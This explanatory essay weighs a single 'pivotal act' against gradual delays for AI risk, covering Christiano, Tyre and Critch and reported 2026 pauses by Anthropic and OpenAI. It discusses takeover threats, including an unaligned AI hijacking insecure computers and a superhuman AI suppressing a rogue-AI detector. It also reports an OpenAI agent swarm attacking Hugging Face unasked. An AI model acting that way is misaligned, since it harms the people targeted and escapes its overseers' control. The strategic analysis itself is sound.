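The owner can influence alignment, growth and internal politics, but can't change whether resources beat intelligence or whether a cheap unstoppable weapon exists. The owner might learn the answers to those two questions only after giving up control.

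## Would many smaller delays do the same work?

If a decisive act only gains time, other measures can gain time too. Companies can secure their computers better, researchers can reduce the resources alignment requires, and governments can regulate. Each gains far less time than melting every chip would, but none requires an attack, and many people can work on them at once.

### Christiano's case against a single act

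Paul Christiano, who had asked for safe methods that can keep up with unsafe ones, argued for this approach in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI systems might take power from people abruptly and for good, and that getting the whole world not to build them would be very hard. But he thought the search for a pivotal act was misguided, because aligned AIs could reduce the danger in less dramatic ways. They could speed up alignment research, show people convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively.

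Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. Suppose an unaligned AI could break into a million poorly secured computers and run copies of itself on them. If aligned AIs have already fixed the security holes, it can't. If they also do most of the paid AI work, the unaligned AI will have trouble earning the money to rent computers instead. Thousands of companies could close off such opportunities without any plan to save the world.

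Christiano also expects AI to improve gradually. Yudkowsky's act needs an AI that can do something like design machines to melt GPUs, and Christiano thinks weaker systems will have sped up research of every kind before anyone has such an AI. He argues that an AI that doubles the speed of AI research should greatly speed up alignment research too, and that people could use its ideas because in almost every field it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it. He concedes that this doesn't make the problem go away, since AIs might fail at alignment just as people have.

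Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how governments would respond. A developer strong enough to take away everyone's powerful computers could also dictate a new world order, so states would correctly see that developer as a threat to their existence. Persuading governments to restrict dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival. His argument is weakest where it relies on demonstrations of danger to persuade governments. Christiano writes that the world might respond unproductively even with a consensus about the risk, and that COVID-19 had lowered his confidence.

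### A year of delay for each year of work

In the discussion of his post, Christiano thought it plausible that each year people spent reducing the cost of alignment or slowing unaligned AI could delay the danger by more than a year, even without help from AI. As long as that rate held, these small measures would keep the danger from getting closer.

Suppose somebody will cross the danger threshold in T years if nobody intervenes, and each year of work postpones that date by d years. After n years, T − n(1 − d) years are left. The table uses an invented T of five years.

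| Delay gained per year of work | Time left after five years | Years until someone crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 |
| 0.5 years | 2.5 years | 10 |
| 0.8 years | 4 years | 25 |
| 1 year | 5 years | Never, while the work goes on at this rate |
| 1.2 years | 6 years | Never, while the work goes on at this rate |

Slowing AI research this year can gain at most one year, even if all research worldwide stops. A measure can gain more only if its effects last. Diplomats might spend two years on a treaty that halves the pace of progress for the next twenty, which would gain ten years. Better computer security can also help, because an AI then has to be more capable before it can cause a catastrophe. But inspectors would have to enforce the treaty for all twenty years, and engineers would have to keep finding security holes before attackers do. The people who rely on these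 measures take on a lasting duty much like that of the owner of a decisive AI, except that they share it.

The yearly gain may also shrink as people use up the easiest measures. If the first year of work gains 1.2 years of delay and each later year gains 0.1 less than the one before, somebody crosses the threshold in the thirteenth year.

But people may not need to gain a full year for each year of work. Christiano pointed out that solving alignment might not require a long delay in calendar time. If the work would take thirty years at today's speed and AI triples that speed, it will take ten. In the table, people have ten years if each year of work gains half a year.

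### Compounding power

Eli Tyre replied that people might make the world safer gradually, but must eventually reach a state in which no AI or group of AIs can pull ahead and gain decisive power. He expected AI systems to increase their power much faster than others could copy their innovations, so a small difference in growth rates would soon become a huge difference in power. Every proposal he knew of that would prevent this looked to him like a pivotal act.

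The size of the difference depends on the number of doublings. If one AI project grows 10% faster than the rest of the world, it doubles eleven times while the rest doubles ten times, so its size relative to the rest doubles. After the rest has doubled 100 times, the project's relative size has grown about a thousandfold. If the world's industry doubled once a year, Forethought's estimate for soon after AGI, the twofold gain would take ten years. If it doubled every month, the twofold gain would take ten months and the thousandfold gain a little over eight years.

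Another commenter replied to Tyre that growing is much easier with trade, and that if both sides share the gains evenly, the rest of the world gains as much as the fast grower. Suppose a project starts with 1 unit of output and everyone else has 99, and that trade adds one unit a year to each side. In the first year the project doubles while the others grow by 1%. After 49 years it has 50 units and the others have 148, and it is growing by only 2% a year. The gap stays at 98 units, so the project can never overtake them.

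The commenter cited the "Asian Tigers", whose economies grew faster than the world's until they had nearly caught up with rich countries, and Tesla, which had increased its revenue by about 50% a year for a decade while selling a tiny share of the world's cars. A car company that refused to trade with anyone could hardly grow at all.

This fits companies and countries better than it fits AI. A project whose machines could run their own mines, factories and laboratories would lose much less by not trading, and an AI that steals computers isn't trading at all. An even split is also only an assumption, and the commenter claimed only that the pattern tends to hold.

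Christiano accepted that small differences compound over many doublings, but thought the argument required many more steps to show that a pivotal act was needed. He wrote that if Tyre were worried only about concentrated power, the answer would be ordinary remedies such as corporate governance. Tyre's conclusion therefore depends on further claims about misalignment, namely that the makers of the AI pulling ahead could not control it.

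### The race before the act

In a 2022 post, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch considered a company that plans to use its AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, for example by hacking them, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or threatening them. He expected the plan to do harm for years beforehand, even if the company never carried it out.

The company would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, which would make other institutions reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its staff would start to suspect newcomers with ordinary opinions of wanting to sabotage the plan. Once the company had a powerful weapon, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Competitors would learn about the plan from people who changed jobs, and would fear for their own safety as well as their market share. Critch expected them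 to race harder and take more risks.

If he is right, a plan meant to end the competitive pressure makes it worse while the first dangerous AIs are being built, even if the act never takes place. He cites no company where this has happened, and he wrote that the successful laboratories did not seem to have such plans. Rivals might also fear any company with an overwhelming AI, whatever its intentions, so giving up the plan would remove only part of their fear.

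Critch agreed that somebody will probably build an unsafe AGI if other projects are allowed to continue, but he denied that the first developer must be the one to stop them. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before AGI and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI. Critch thought humanity should have devices that destroy computer hardware without hurting people, for emergencies such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he objected to AGI developers planning to build them.

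### Many actors, one outcome

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) proposed an alternative that kept the aim of a large change in humanity's course but relied on many institutions to bring it about. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. He argued that a process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it wouldn't alarm everybody.

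Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He added that Critch's proposal is too vague for anyone to tell whether it is less scary than burning all GPUs.

Other commenters raised technical difficulties. One argued that engineers can already build simple machines that are practically impossible to hack, but asked what would count as a sign of a rogue AI and how a detector would tell one from human hackers or a foreign intelligence service. Another replied that a detector would probably be hackable because it would have to process huge amounts of data from insecure systems and accept regular updates. A superhuman AI might then suppress the alarm for long enough to get out of range. The first commenter also suspected that a strong enough device would amount to a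 missile. If the target equipment were in Russia or China, the system would have to fire into another country, possibly because of a false alarm.

Critch asked readers to set aside whether his example would work, and he didn't claim that humanity would manage the coordination. His argument is about who should act, and on that question his approach has a real advantage. If several states that are independent of each other own parts of the system, one ruler can't easily turn it on everyone else. But somebody still has to keep watching the world's computers, however many people helped to build the system.

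### A moratorium that works

In another discussion, a commenter denied that pivotal acts have to be unilateral and argued that an international moratorium that actually helped would be a pivotal act itself. This is right as a matter of definition, because Arbital's test concerns the size of the effect and not the number of people responsible. The commenter's more useful point was that a moratorium enforced with today's tools probably won't last until people have solved alignment, and that limited AIs could strengthen it step by step:

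1. Governments begin a moratorium with the tools they have, such as tracking chips.
2. Limited AIs improve computer security and the control of chips, so the moratorium can last longer.
3. Other limited AIs, which the moratorium permits, go on producing medical advances, so people give up less by keeping it.
4. Researchers learn from each kind of limited AI how to build a slightly more powerful one safely, until they are ready for superintelligence.

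Each step gains time for the next. If each step also cut the yearly risk of failure by a constant proportion, the total risk would stay finite, as lasting control requires. The early steps need only weak AIs, so an error in one of them should do less harm than an error in an AI built to melt every GPU. But the same progress could undo the moratorium. In particular, the commenter thinks the ability to build computers molecule by molecule can't end well unless computing power is already under firm control.

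The opponent in this exchange couldn't imagine agencies within the American government agreeing on such a plan, let alone the United States and the European Union. Even if one government did adopt superhuman enforcement tools, the move would surprise most other people with influence. The opponent expected the resulting distrust and conflict to increase the danger, even if AGI was delayed.

### Pacing the frontier

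The events of late 2026 give a small test of these arguments. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, to slow down. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much, but he calls current models a "gold mine" of insight. Like Christiano, he expects people to learn about alignment from the systems they have.

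Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed independent evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments. He called this "pacing the frontier" and stressed that it didn't mean halting training.

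The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that same month to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company argued common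 standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind competitors.

Anthropic also announced a delay on the same day. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't seem to have reacted badly to the decision, though other news may have affected the price.

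If only the leader waits, it can't postpone the date when someone crosses the danger threshold by more than its lead. A company three months ahead would use up almost half of that lead with one six-week delay, and nearly all of it with two. A six-week delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Delaying one training run doesn't stop all progress, but even if it did for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

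### What the companies will do alone

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that six more generations of models would bring an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, and that there would be no progress during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that AI by 84 days, which he thought was probably an overestimate.

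Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. By the same arithmetic, that would gain 12 to 18 months over six generations, which is close to the year or two he asked for. He is willing to wait only 14 days alone, so on Häggström's assumptions competition shortens the total delay by about nine to fifteen months. If a new generation would otherwise take six months, the 14-day wait gains about 26 days a year and the 90-day wait about four months, both well short of Christiano's year for a year. To make up the difference, the extra time would have to make alignment research much more productive.

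Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally. He supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), a position Scott Alexander has argued against. Stopping alone would gain little time directly, for the same reason that a six-week delay gains little, so the case for it depends on the example persuading governments or rivals to stop too.

Amodei (2026) also relies on example, but from a company that keeps developing AI. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is competitive pressure in favour of safety, and OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the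 Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving evaluators the full access that employees have, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Fear of losing secrets to competitors has weakened the measure meant to let the companies trust each other.

So far, the pauses have mostly shifted competitive pressure without reducing it. Each company gained some weeks for safety work, while its rivals gained the same weeks to catch up. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, written the day after the announcement, Gangwar (2026) could only ask whether anyone else would follow.

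Binding rules might ease the pressure between American companies. Amodei wants a law that would let the authorities block the training of a model whose safeguards had not kept pace. OpenAI's proposal relies instead on agreement among developers, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

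Neither proposal would bind China by itself. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American ones. If a 60-to-90-day wait set American companies back by its full length in every generation while Chinese developers kept going, the lead would be gone after two to six generations. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. These controls are legal and far milder than melting GPUs, but they too would have to keep working for as long as the slowdown lasted. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger, and China a weaker objection to a full pause, than Amodei implies. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause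 if every relevant country joined.
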